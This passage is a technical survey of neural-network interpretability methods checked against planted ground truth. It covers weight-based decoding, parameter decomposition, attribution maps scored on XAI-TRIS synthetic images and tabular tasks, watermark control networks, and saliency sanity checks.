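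Adding Gaussian noise to the training images made the eigenvectors look much more like digits. Other kinds of noise worked less well, and smooth patches of noise did not fix the overfitting at all. Weight decay hardly changed the eigenvectors but shrank the many small eigenvalues, which leaves fewer eigenvectors to inspect. According to the paper's main text, noise also reduces the number of important eigenvectors, but the measurements in an appendix show an increase.

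The main limitation is that the network must be trained with bilinear layers. These may perform almost as well as standard layers, since Pearce and colleagues' bilinear language model reached a loss of 1.337 in the time a standard design took to reach 1.336. Another limitation is that the eigenvectors of one output must be perpendicular, while the features a network uses need not be, so Pearce and colleagues don't guarantee that each eigenvector corresponds to one feature.

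### Codes shared between neurons

In a ReLU network, several neurons may work together on one feature while each of them also works on others. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, studied this in networks trained on Boolean formulas. Most of their formulas were in disjunctive normal form, which means that they are true if at least one clause is true, and a clause is true if all its inputs are. An example is

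$$(x_3 \wedge x_6) \vee (x_2 \wedge x_4) \vee (x_7 \wedge x_9)$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". A single neuron can compute a clause of two inputs that are 0 or 1, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 + x_6 - 1)$ is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. According to Adler and colleagues' hypothesis, which they call feature channel coding, a network computes each clause on several neurons at once. This set of neurons is the clause's code, and different codes can share neurons.

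In a network that they built by hand to illustrate the idea, the clause $x_3 \wedge x_6$ has neurons 4 and 10 as its code. The weight columns for $x_3$ and $x_6$ are therefore identical, with a 1 in rows 4 and 10 and zeros elsewhere. To decode such a network, a person can proceed as follows:

1. Replace every first-layer weight by its sign: positive, negative or zero.
2. Look for columns that are positive on the same set of neurons.
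3. Read each group of matching columns as a clause, and the neurons they share as its code.

Columns 3 and 6 match, which gives the clause $x_3 \wedge x_6$. A picture of neuron 4 alone could be misleading. Suppose neuron 4 also belongs to the code for $x_2 \wedge x_4$, along with neuron 7. Neuron 4 then has positive weights on four inputs and turns on when $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both on, although no clause contains that pair. But neurons 7 and 10 stay off, so neither code is fully active, and a later threshold can reject the false match.

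Sharing neurons in this way can greatly reduce the number needed. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) gives a construction that computes $m$ such pairs without error, using a number of neurons that grows only as $\sqrt{m}\log m$. Adler and colleagues report that training produces something similar, and that matching sign patterns appear in the trained weights far more often than they would by chance. For formulas without negated inputs, and for a one-dimensional imitation of a vision task, they extracted the codes and the computation from the weights alone. The thresholds in trained networks are not exactly 1, which is one reason to look at the signs of the weights instead of their sizes.

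The formula someone reads from the weights can differ from the one the designer planted. Adler and colleagues also used formulas in conjunctive normal form, such as $(a \vee b) \wedge (c \vee d)$, and found that the network learned a code like the one for disjunctive formulas. This formula is false exactly when $a$ and $b$ are both off or $c$ and $d$ are both off. A network can therefore detect these two cases, for instance with $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$, and negate the result. A researcher who looked for positive weights on $a$ and $b$ would find negative ones, even though the network computes the planted rule correctly.

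The codes become unreliable when the formula is too large for the network. With ten neurons and two neurons per code, there are 45 possible codes, but at most five can be used together without sharing neurons. As clauses are added, codes overlap more and false matches become more common. Adler and colleagues found that accuracy falls once the codes no longer fit, and that the network doesn't seem to have another strategy. Most of their evidence comes from networks with one hidden layer, and they describe their work on deeper networks as preliminary.

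### Interference weights

Overlapping codes also create connections that serve no purpose. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied them in a network that has to copy 100 inputs through a hidden layer of only 20 dimensions:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

The matrix $U = W^\top W$ gives the effective weight from every input to every output. Copying needs only the 100 weights on its diagonal, which connect each input to its own output. But the other 9,900 can't all be zero. If each diagonal weight is 1, the eigenvalues of $U$ add up to 100. At most 20 of them are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least $20 \times 5^2 = 500$. The squares of all the weights in $U$ have the same sum as the squares of the eigenvalues, and the diagonal contributes only 100, so the other 9,900 weights must have a root-mean-square size of at least 0.2.

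Reading $U$ as a list of connections turns up thousands that the task doesn't need. Olah and colleagues call these interference weights, and suggest identifying them by setting each weight to zero and measuring how the network's loss (its error in training) changes. Removing a useful weight raises the loss, while removing an interference weight leaves it about the same or lowers it.

Comparing two training runs also helps distinguish useful weights from interference weights. Olah and colleagues retrained the network from a different random start and plotted each weight against its counterpart in the first run. The useful weights were clearly positive in both runs, while the interference weights were unrelated across runs.

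In this network the useful weights are also larger, so a cut-off by size would separate most of them from the interference weights. Olah and colleagues therefore built a harder case, in which the network had to compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + v)$ for a sparse random matrix $A$, with 128 features in 16 dimensions. The useful weights varied in size, and their sizes overlapped with those of the interference weights, so no cut-off could separate the two. Measuring every weight's effect on the loss would work in a network this small, but it would take too much computation in a large one. Olah and colleagues compared substitutes that need less computation, such as a weight's average effect on the output. They present all these results in an informal note and advise low confidence in them.

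Interference weights belong in the correct answer if the goal is to predict everything the network does, but they are noise if the goal is to describe what it has learned to do. They affect the output, so a test that alters one input and measures the change will detect them. They may even help explain adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network.

### Splitting the weights into components

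Parameter decomposition rewrites all of a network's weights as a sum of components, each of which the network needs on only a few inputs. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It trains the components to meet three objectives:

- The components add up to the original weights.
- As few components as possible are enough to reproduce the network's output on any one input.
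- Each component is simple, which means that its matrices have low rank.

For each batch of inputs, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters. It then keeps a fixed number of the most important components, runs the network with only those, and adjusts them until the output matches the original network's.

Braun and colleagues first tried this on the copying network described above, with either 5 features in 2 dimensions or 40 in 10. They reasoned that the correct components should be the individual columns of $W$, because the first multiplication uses only column $c$ when only feature $c$ is active. Standard tools such as singular value decomposition can't find these components, because they return at most two for a matrix with two rows.

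In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) reduced the compute the method needs and made it less sensitive to its settings. They build each weight matrix from rank-one pieces, so they no longer need the simplicity objective. For every input, a small MLP predicts the importance of each piece as a number $g$ between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the piece by a random number between $g$ and 1, so a piece with $g = 1$ stays intact and one with $g = 0$ may shrink by any amount. Training requires the output to stay the same under this random scaling and also pushes every $g$ towards zero, so a piece should keep a high $g$ only if the output depends on it.

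The table compares the recovered components with the true columns of $W$. A perfect result would be 1 in every cell.

| Network | Method | Cosine similarity | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | Attribution-based | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | Stochastic | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | Attribution-based | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | Stochastic | 1.000 | 1.010 |

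Both methods found the right directions, but the attribution-based components were about 7% to 11% too short. However, the scores compare each column of $W$ only with the corresponding column of the component that fits it best, so they don't measure what else that component contains. A single component equal to the whole of $W$ would score a perfect 1 on both measures without separating anything. This matters less for the stochastic method because all the columns of a rank-one piece are parallel, so one piece can't match five different directions.

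Bushnaq and colleagues also inserted an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, into the middle of the network. The network needs all of this matrix on almost every input, so splitting it into one part per feature would be wrong. For five features in two dimensions, the stochastic method correctly found five parts for $W$ and two that together made up the identity matrix. The attribution-based method failed on this network.

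Later work identified two weaknesses that these tests didn't reveal. One is that when a network contains two copies of a mechanism and either is sufficient, the decomposition tends to find only one, because it favours using few components. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) confirmed this with a small transformer (the type of network used for language models) that had learned redundant ways to copy a number. The decomposition missed many of the duplicates.

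Shrinking pieces at random can also be too weak a test. Suppose that, of 100 supposedly unneeded pieces, 50 each add 0.1 to the output and 50 each subtract 0.1, so that they cancel. Shrinking each by a random amount typically changes the output by only about 0.3. Removing only the 50 negative ones changes it by 5, but random sampling will practically never do this. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore search for the most harmful combination during training and require the output to stay close to the original under that combination too. They applied this version to a language model with 67 million parameters, for which the correct answer is not known.

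### A toy model with the wrong answer key

Braun and colleagues also wanted to test parameter decomposition on a network that computes more functions than it has neurons. They trained an MLP with 50 hidden neurons to output $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of 100 inputs. The inputs lay between −1 and 1, and most were zero at any time. The network first turned the inputs into a list of 1,000 numbers by giving each input a fixed random direction $e_i$ of length 1. A residual connection carried this list past the hidden layer, and the network read the outputs along the same directions. The residual connection was supposed to supply $x_i$, leaving the 50 neurons to compute 100 ReLU functions.

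A simple strategy is to compute 50 of the functions perfectly and ignore the rest. The average squared error for an ignored function is

$$\frac{1}{2}\int_0^1 x^2\,dx = \frac{1}{6}$$

so the average over all 100 functions is 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained network did better than this and treated all the inputs about equally. It therefore seemed to compute all 100 functions by sharing neurons, and the expected answer was one component per function.

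Both decomposition methods found 100 components in the first weight matrix, one for each input, and these closely matched how the original network used its neurons. For the second matrix, the attribution-based method also found 100 components, but the stochastic method found 50 pieces that were active together and so formed one large component. Bushnaq and colleagues think the earlier, attribution-based result came from a poor choice of how many components to keep, though they had been unsure of the right answer.

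Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that the network's advantage came from a flaw in the setup. The random directions are not exactly perpendicular, so reading along $e_i$ also picks up a little of every other active input. If $E$ is the matrix with the $e_i$ as columns, the direct connection supplies $E^\top E x$ instead of $x$. The hidden layer has to make up the difference:

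$$x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - E^\top E x = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - E^\top E$$

The designers had thus unintentionally added a second task, reproducing the mixing matrix $M$. Its entries are small, typically about 0.03, but there are 9,900 of them.

A rough calculation shows how the extra task can lower the error. When one input is positive, the hidden layer should output $(I + M)x$, but 50 neurons can reproduce this in only 50 of 100 directions. If $M$ is zero, all directions matter equally and the network loses half of the target. Otherwise, $M$ stretches some directions and shrinks others, so the network can reproduce the stretched ones and lose less. When the input is negative, the target is only $Mx$, so outputting zero adds little error. If we ignore the limits that ReLU places on the weights, this gives an error of about 0.064, well below 0.0833.

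Bhagat and colleagues' experiments support this explanation. When they trained the network with $M = 0$ and sparse inputs, it no longer beat the simple strategy. The error fell as they increased the size of $M$'s entries to about 0.03, and rose again when the entries were much larger. The neurons' weights lay mostly in the 50 directions that $M$ stretched most. When they trained a network with mixing and then continued training without it, the error immediately returned to that of the simple strategy. They did not fully work out how the network operates, so they included "probably" in their title.

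The answer key therefore described what the designers asked for, 100 separate ReLU functions, rather than what the network computed. Braun and colleagues called the behaviour "compressed computation" because they already suspected that it differed from true computation in superposition. The methods' descriptions of the first matrix may still be accurate. With sparse inputs, the network uses each input's weights only when that input is active, so one component per input is a natural result whatever those weights compute. Finding 100 components was therefore weak evidence that the network computed 100 functions.

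Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, repaired the test. They removed the direct connection, which makes $M$ zero, and trained the network to minimise the fourth power of the error instead of the square. A network might make an error of 1 on one function and none on another, or an error of 0.7 on both. The squared errors add up to 1 and 0.98, which are nearly equal, but the fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.48, so the new loss strongly favours spreading the error.

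With squared error, the repaired network still learned only half the functions. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well, and the simple strategy's loss was about 28 times as high. Each input had large positive weights, averaging 0.34, to five to seven neurons and slightly negative weights to the others. Each neuron had large positive weights from 10 to 12 inputs. These sets of neurons resemble the codes that Adler and colleagues found for Boolean clauses.

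Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this reading by intervention. They took the hidden activations that one input produced and moved them to the neurons of another input's code. In every case, the largest output was then the one for the second input. They also rebuilt the network from its codes and three numbers: one value for all the large weights, one for all the small ones, and a scale for the output weights, which otherwise come from a formula that approximately reverses the input weights. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times that of the trained one. Codes they designed themselves did about as well, so it matters little which neurons are assigned to which input. They can't yet fully explain the remaining difference, but they plan to use the network as a known solution for checking parameter decomposition.

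## Scoring attribution maps against planted shapes

Reading the weights works only for networks whose design allows it. Attribution methods work on almost any network because they need only its outputs or gradients, but they explain one prediction at a time. When the synthetic data contains a planted shape, researchers can score an attribution map by the share of importance it assigns to that shape.

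### Four common methods

Let $f$ be the network's output for the class it predicted, and $x$ the image. The simplest map is the gradient, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which measures how fast the output changes as pixel $i$ changes. Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, so a pixel with value 0 gets no importance.

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline image $b$ to the actual one and multiplies the average by the difference between them:

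$$(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b+t(x-b)\big)\,dt$$

SHAP estimates Shapley values. If $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are known, and there are $n$ inputs, then input $i$ gets

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)$$

This is the change in the expected output when input $i$ becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the inputs could become known.

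LIME masks random parts of the image and fits a weighted sum to the network's outputs. If $z$ lists which parts are visible (1) or masked (0), and $x_z$ is the masked image, LIME chooses the weights $w$ and constant $c$ that minimise

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\big(f(x_z)-c-w^\top z\big)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The fitted weights form the attribution map, and $\pi(z)$ gives lightly masked images more influence on the fit. KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values, uses the same fit with a particular $\pi$ and no penalty.

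These methods can disagree even about a single neuron. Suppose the network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2-1)$ and both inputs are 1, so the output is 2. With zero as the baseline, the attributions are:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| SHAP | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, with equal $\pi$ and no penalty | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Integrated Gradients gives two thirds of the gradient because the neuron is off for the first third of the path. SHAP gives $x_1$ a score of 1.5, the average of the increase in output from switching it on when $x_2$ is off (1) and when $x_2$ is on (2). Each number is correct by its method's definition. Tests with planted shapes measure only where the importance falls, so they don't require a choice between these definitions.

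### The XAI-TRIS experiment

Clark and colleagues tested sixteen attribution methods in this way on 64×64-pixel images. They generated most of the images from the equation

$$x=\alpha\,R(Ha)+(1-\alpha)\,G\eta$$

Here $a$ is a tetromino shaped like a T or an L, $H$ blurs its edges slightly, and $R$ moves and rotates it in the one task that needs this. The background is $\eta$, which $G$ smooths in some versions, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shape. There were four tasks:

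- **Linear:** class 0 has a T near the top left, and class 1 has an L near the bottom right.
- **Multiplicative:** the shapes and places are the same, but the shape scales the background instead of adding to it, so $x=(1-\alpha Ha)\,G\eta$. With noise that averages zero, this changes how much the pixels vary but not their average brightness, so a linear classifier can't do better than chance.
- **Moving:** each image has a smaller T or L in a random place, turned by a multiple of 90 degrees.
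- **XOR:** both shapes are in every image. In class 0 they are both brighter or both darker than the background, and in class 1 one is brighter and the other darker.

Each task had three kinds of background: independent noise in every pixel, smoothed noise, and greyscale photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. Smoothing turns pixels around a shape into suppressor variables. Each combination of task and background had 40,000 images, including 2,000 for testing.

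Clark and colleagues trained a four-layer MLP and a convolutional network (CNN) on every task, and a linear classifier on the linear task only. The table gives the average test accuracy over five training runs, in per cent.

| Task | Independent noise: MLP | CNN | Smoothed noise: MLP | CNN | Photographs: MLP | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 87.9 | 90.1 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 86.2 | 93.9 |
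| Multiplicative | 85.8 | 100.0 | 89.2 | 98.5 | 91.2 | 91.3 |
| Moving | 88.9 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 99.9 |
| XOR | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

They ran the attribution methods mostly with default settings, and only on images that all the relevant networks had classified correctly. For comparison, they scored four maps that don't depend on the network: the outputs of two edge-detecting filters, random numbers, and the image itself.

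### Three scores

If the planted region has $k$ pixels, precision is the fraction of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels that lie inside it. Importance mass accuracy, like the score of Zhou and colleagues, is the share of all importance that lies inside the region. The earth mover's score is based on the least work needed to move the importance so that it is spread evenly over the planted region, where work is the amount moved times the distance. The score is 1 minus this work divided by the longest distance in the image, so higher is better.

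For an 8×8 image with a 2×2 block planted in the top left corner, the scores for four possible maps are:

| Map | Precision | Earth mover's score | Importance mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The block, shifted one pixel to the right | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| The top half of the block and two pixels in the bottom row below it | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 94% on one block pixel and 2% on each of three pixels next to the block | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
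| Equal importance everywhere | 0.06 | about 0.5 | 0.06 |

Only the earth mover's score distinguishes the near miss in the first row from the far miss in the second. The third map would be accurate if the network used only one of the four planted pixels, but it scores low on precision. Clark and colleagues accept that a network may use only part of a shape, so they emphasise the other two scores, which penalise such a map little or not at all.

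The last row shows why a score needs a baseline. A blank map gets about 0.5 on the earth mover's score, which might look decent. Its importance mass accuracy equals the fraction of the image that the planted region covers. Before blurring, that fraction is 12.5% for the two fixed shapes in XAI-TRIS but only 1.6% for a moving shape, so the same score means different things in different tasks.

### An edge detector that beats the attribution methods

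No method was best overall, and scores varied greatly between tasks and networks. Most methods did worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise. On smoothed noise, one of the edge filters beat nearly all the methods in the moving and XOR tasks.

The Laplace filter adds up a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel itself. The result is close to zero where brightness changes gradually and large where it changes suddenly. Smoothed noise changes gradually and the shapes have fairly sharp outlines, so the filter highlights the outlines and little else. It would produce the same map for a network with random weights. A method can therefore score well on these images without reflecting anything about the network.

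The attribution maps could have scored badly because the network used the background, so the filter's success doesn't show that the attribution methods were wrong about the network. A network can use the background even with independent noise, where there are no suppressors. By a rough calculation, the accuracy ceiling for the linear task with independent noise is about 92%, but the MLP reached only 87.9%. If the MLP behaves like a linear classifier here, about 30% of the sum of its squared weights must come from random weights that only add noise. Each of these weights is small, but most are on the background, which is about seven times as large as the shapes. A perfectly faithful gradient map of this network would have an importance mass accuracy of only about 0.43.

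The type of network also affected the scores. The CNN's maps scored better in the moving task, while the MLP's maps scored relatively better in the multiplicative and XOR tasks. Clark and colleagues warn that a user choosing between two equally accurate networks may not realise how different their explanations are. But the networks may have solved the task differently, in which case their maps should differ.

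### The dispute over suppressor variables

Clark and colleagues treat importance assigned to suppressor variables as an error because people who see a highlighted input often assume it is related to the outcome. Wilming and colleagues give the example of a disease that is equally common in both sexes but is diagnosed using a blood marker whose normal level differs between them. A model can diagnose the disease more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex from the patient's reading. If the explanation highlights sex, a clinician may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk.

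*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) raises a related problem with explanations that recommend changes. Changing a suppressor can change the model's output without affecting the real outcome. In the clinician's case, correcting a wrongly recorded sex might change the diagnosis but would not change whether the patient is ill.

The opposing view is that an explanation of a model should show whatever the model uses. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* gives the hypothetical example of X-rays in which every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A network would learn to detect the cross, so a good map should highlight it even if a doctor thinks the map is wrong. However, both sides can accept this example, because the cross predicts the label. They disagree only about inputs that the network uses but that don't predict the label by themselves.

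The smallest such case has two inputs, $x_1=s+d$ and $x_2=d$, where $s$ determines the label and $d$ is noise. The network computes $x_1-x_2$, which equals $s$ exactly. Its gradient is $(1,-1)$, while a map that leaves out the suppressor is $(1,0)$. The two maps score as follows:

| Map | Importance mass accuracy if only $x_1$ counts | Importance mass accuracy if both inputs count | Cosine similarity with the network's weights |
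|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,-1)$ | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| $(1,0)$ | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |

The first column uses the data ground truth, and the map that omits half of the network's calculation scores best there. The other two columns use the model ground truth. Importance mass accuracy then gives the maps the same score because it doesn't penalise omissions, so a researcher who chooses this ground truth also needs a score that does.

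The dispute affects how to interpret the lower scores on smoothed noise. In the linear task, the MLP was more accurate on smoothed noise than on independent noise even though the shapes were weaker ($\alpha$ was 0.02 instead of 0.03), so it was probably using pixels around the shapes to cancel noise. Attribution to those pixels would be wrong under the data ground truth but correct under the model ground truth, which is the relevant one when testing whether a method describes the network.

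The clinician's problem is still real, but addressing it doesn't require a map that omits part of what the model does. A researcher can test separately whether an input affects the output and whether it predicts the label by itself, and report both results. The report would then list sex as an input that the model uses but that doesn't predict the disease by itself.

### Removing suppressors from the map

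PatternLocal, which *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* introduced in 2025, takes the first side of the dispute. It extends the covariance correction that Haufe and colleagues developed for linear classifiers to individual predictions of nonlinear networks:

1. Fit a weighted sum $\tilde y=w^\top x$ to the network's behaviour around the image, for instance with LIME.
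2. Weight the training images by how similar they are to this image.
3. Give each pixel its covariance with $\tilde y$ over the weighted images, divided by the variance of $\tilde y$ plus a small constant.

The paper illustrates this with an XOR problem. The inputs are $x_1=s_1+d$, $x_2=s_2-d$ and $x_3=d$, and the label is the sign of $s_1s_2$. The best classifier computes $(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)$, whose gradient is $(s_2,\ s_1,\ s_1-s_2)$. If $s_1=2$ and $s_2=1$, the gradient is $(1,2,1)$, so the suppressor $x_3$ gets as much importance as $x_1$. PatternLocal's scores are proportional to $(1,2,0)$.

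This calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, which would no longer apply if PatternLocal gave weight only to training images extremely close to the one it explains. With the usual bell-shaped weighting, the inputs would vary almost independently within such a small neighbourhood, so the correction would have almost no effect.

On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods for an MLP in the XOR task and in the moving task with independent noise. In the moving task with smoothed noise, it beat the other attribution methods but matched or did worse than the edge filters. The researchers also varied the mix of independent and smoothed noise in the XOR task. As the share of smoothed noise rose, every other method's score got worse, while PatternLocal's stayed about the same.

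The comparison favours PatternLocal in two ways. First, the researchers tuned each method's settings on validation images to bring its maps as close as possible to the planted shapes, and PatternLocal had four settings to tune while several other methods had none. This tuning would be impossible on ordinary data, which has no planted shapes. Second, the maps are scored against the data ground truth, which PatternLocal's correction aims to recover.

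The results were weaker on brain scans with artificial lesions. Over the whole map, PatternLocal's average transport distance was 0.166, worse than Integrated Gradients' 0.101. When the researchers counted only regions with importance above 0.9, PatternLocal did better, with a distance of 0.102 against 0.166 for Integrated Gradients. But 83% of PatternLocal's remaining importance fell outside the lesions, compared with 54% for Integrated Gradients.

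### The same test on tables

The spatial scores don't apply to tables, but the test works in the same way. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, trained MLPs with four hidden layers on tables with 20 columns, of which only five or six mattered. Each row had three scores, and its label was the class with the highest score after the addition of some noise. In the linear task, the scores were weighted sums of five columns. In the other two they were:

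| Task | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | $\sin x_0+x_1^2$ | $x_2x_3+x_4$ | $\cos(x_0+x_1)+x_3^2$ |
| Interactions | $x_0x_1+x_2$ | $x_3x_4+x_5$ | $x_0x_3+x_1x_4$ |

Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, first computes the gradient $g$ for every training row and averages the products:

$$M=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i g_i^\top$$

It keeps only the eigenvectors of $M$ with large eigenvalues and multiplies the row's gradient by the result. This favours directions in which the network's output changes strongly across the training data. Finally, it multiplies each entry by the distance between the input and its average. The table gives the share of importance that each method assigned to irrelevant columns, so lower is better.

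| Method | Linear | Nonlinear | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| SHAP | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Input × gradient | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Equal importance everywhere | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

AGOP-IxG looks best, but it may give too little importance to columns that the network uses. The networks classified about 92%, 85% and 84% of the test rows correctly in the three tasks. Katakam reports that the network reached 100% accuracy on the training rows in the two nonlinear tasks, although noise had changed some of their labels. A network can fit such labels only by memorising them, and the irrelevant columns would help it tell the rows apart. The importance that attribution maps assign to those columns may therefore be partly correct. Shuffling the irrelevant columns and measuring how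 much the network's output changes would show how much of that importance is correct.

The answer key also assumes that the network computes the same three scores as the labelling rule. But the predicted class depends only on the differences between the scores, so a network could subtract the same function of the input from all three and make identical predictions. The correct attributions for its scores would then differ from the answer key.

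Katakam also compared the methods on two real datasets by replacing the columns each method ranked highest with the column averages and retraining the network. A better ranking should make accuracy fall faster. The methods were almost tied, and AGOP-IxG came last on one dataset and third of five on the other.

### Watermarks and control networks

All these scores are for networks that had learned the planted feature. To find out how much of a score depends on what the network learned, researchers can compute it for a network that hasn't learned the feature. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) did this in *Feature salience*, using a light, translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs. They trained CNNs on three versions of the data: one with the watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, one with it on half of each, and one with no watermarks.

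Their measure of performance was the probability that a network gives a random dog photograph a higher "dog" score than a random cat photograph.

| Training data | Tested with the watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with it equally common | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Watermark equally common | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

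The first network got much worse when the watermark stopped predicting the class, so it had learned to use the watermark. The second network's performance hardly changed.

Next, the researchers made a watermarked copy of every test photograph and computed maps for both versions with five attribution methods. For each map, they divided the average importance of pixels in the watermark's area by the average for the whole image. This ratio was typically about 2 for photographs with the watermark and about 1 for those without it, whichever data the network had been trained on. It was higher for the networks that had never seen a watermark than for the others. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the network had learned it as a cue or seen it equally often on both classes explained only 2% or 3%.

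In a well-known earlier case, a map highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses, and researchers took this as evidence that the network had learned to rely on it. They were right that the watermark was more common in one class, but the new results suggest that the map might have looked much the same if the network had learned nothing about the watermark.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect how conspicuous something is, not what the network has learned. They also stored the same photographs with reversed pixel values, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. Two of the methods then gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was there than when it wasn't. Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel's value would behave like this, because a light watermark has high values in the usual encoding and low values in the reversed one.

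But a map that highlights an unfamiliar watermark may still be faithful. The networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean photographs and 0.87 when half the photographs had a watermark, so the watermark did influence their outputs. The experiment shows that these maps are poor evidence of whether a network has learned a cue, but not how accurately they describe the network's response to a given photograph. Comparing each network's outputs on a photograph with and without the watermark would measure the watermark's effect, and the maps could be checked against that.

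Control networks go back to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018). They compared maps of a trained network with maps of the same network after replacing its weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer from the output down. They also compared maps of networks trained on correct labels with maps of networks that had memorised shuffled labels. Their networks included an MLP trained on MNIST.

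The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests, as it should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, hardly changed when the weights became random. The signs of the Integrated Gradients scores became unrelated to the original ones, but the image was still recognisable in the map because multiplying by the input preserves the input's outline. The background of an MNIST image is zero, so even a random gradient times the input is zero everywhere except on the digit.

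In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that similar maps from a trained and a random network aren't always a sign of failure. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so both maps could reasonably highlight it. They therefore added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each MNIST image and trained one network to name the added shape and another to name the digit. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. In the examples they show, the gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object relevant to each network's task, and the maps looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation had failed the earlier test, so the result of a randomisation check depends on the task. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises the version of the check that randomises layers from the output down.

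Training two networks to use different objects in the same images is a better control than random weights, because only the learned feature changes. The XOR images from XAI-TRIS would suit this, since each contains both a T and an L. A designer could train one network to report whether the T is bright or dark, and another to do the same for the L. An edge filter would produce the same map for both networks, so it could not highlight mostly the T for the first and mostly the L for the second.

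## Recovering planted features from hidden activations

Attribution maps assign importance to inputs, so they don't show how a network represents a planted feature internally. Researchers study that by examining the hidden activations. A feature usually affects many neurons. If its presence always adds roughly the same pattern to the activations, that pattern is the feature's direction, and researchers can test whether a method finds it.

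### Equal accuracy, unequal variance

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer MLP on strings of 32 random bits. One output was trained to give the value of a single bit, and another to give the parity of four other bits. The remaining 27 bits were noise. The trained network made no mistakes on either output, even on new strings.

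The researchers then measured how strongly the last hidden layer represented each feature. Let $\phi(x)$ be the activations for input $x$ minus their average, $f(x)$ the centred value of the feature, and $W_f$ the weights that best predict the activations from the feature. The share of the variance that the feature explains is

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(x) - W_f f(x)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(x)\rVert^2}$$

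The single bit explained far more of the variance than the parity did. The bit's share kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the parity.

A network can use both features perfectly and still represent them so unequally. Suppose the activations are $3e\,u + h\,v$, where $e$ and $h$ are the easy and hard features, each −1 or 1, and $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. The easy feature explains $9/(9+1)$, or 90%, of the variance, and the hard one explains 10%. The output weights can divide the component along $u$ by 3, so both outputs are exact.

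In the same example, changing the hard output should take a smaller shift in the activations. Moving them by just over 1 along $v$ can reverse the sign of $h$, while reversing $e$ takes more than 3 along $u$. Lampinen and colleagues found this pattern in their trained network. Shifting the activations along one feature's direction could flip that feature's output on every test string without affecting the other output, and the hard feature needed a smaller shift. The network therefore used the hard feature's direction fully, even though it represented that feature weakly.

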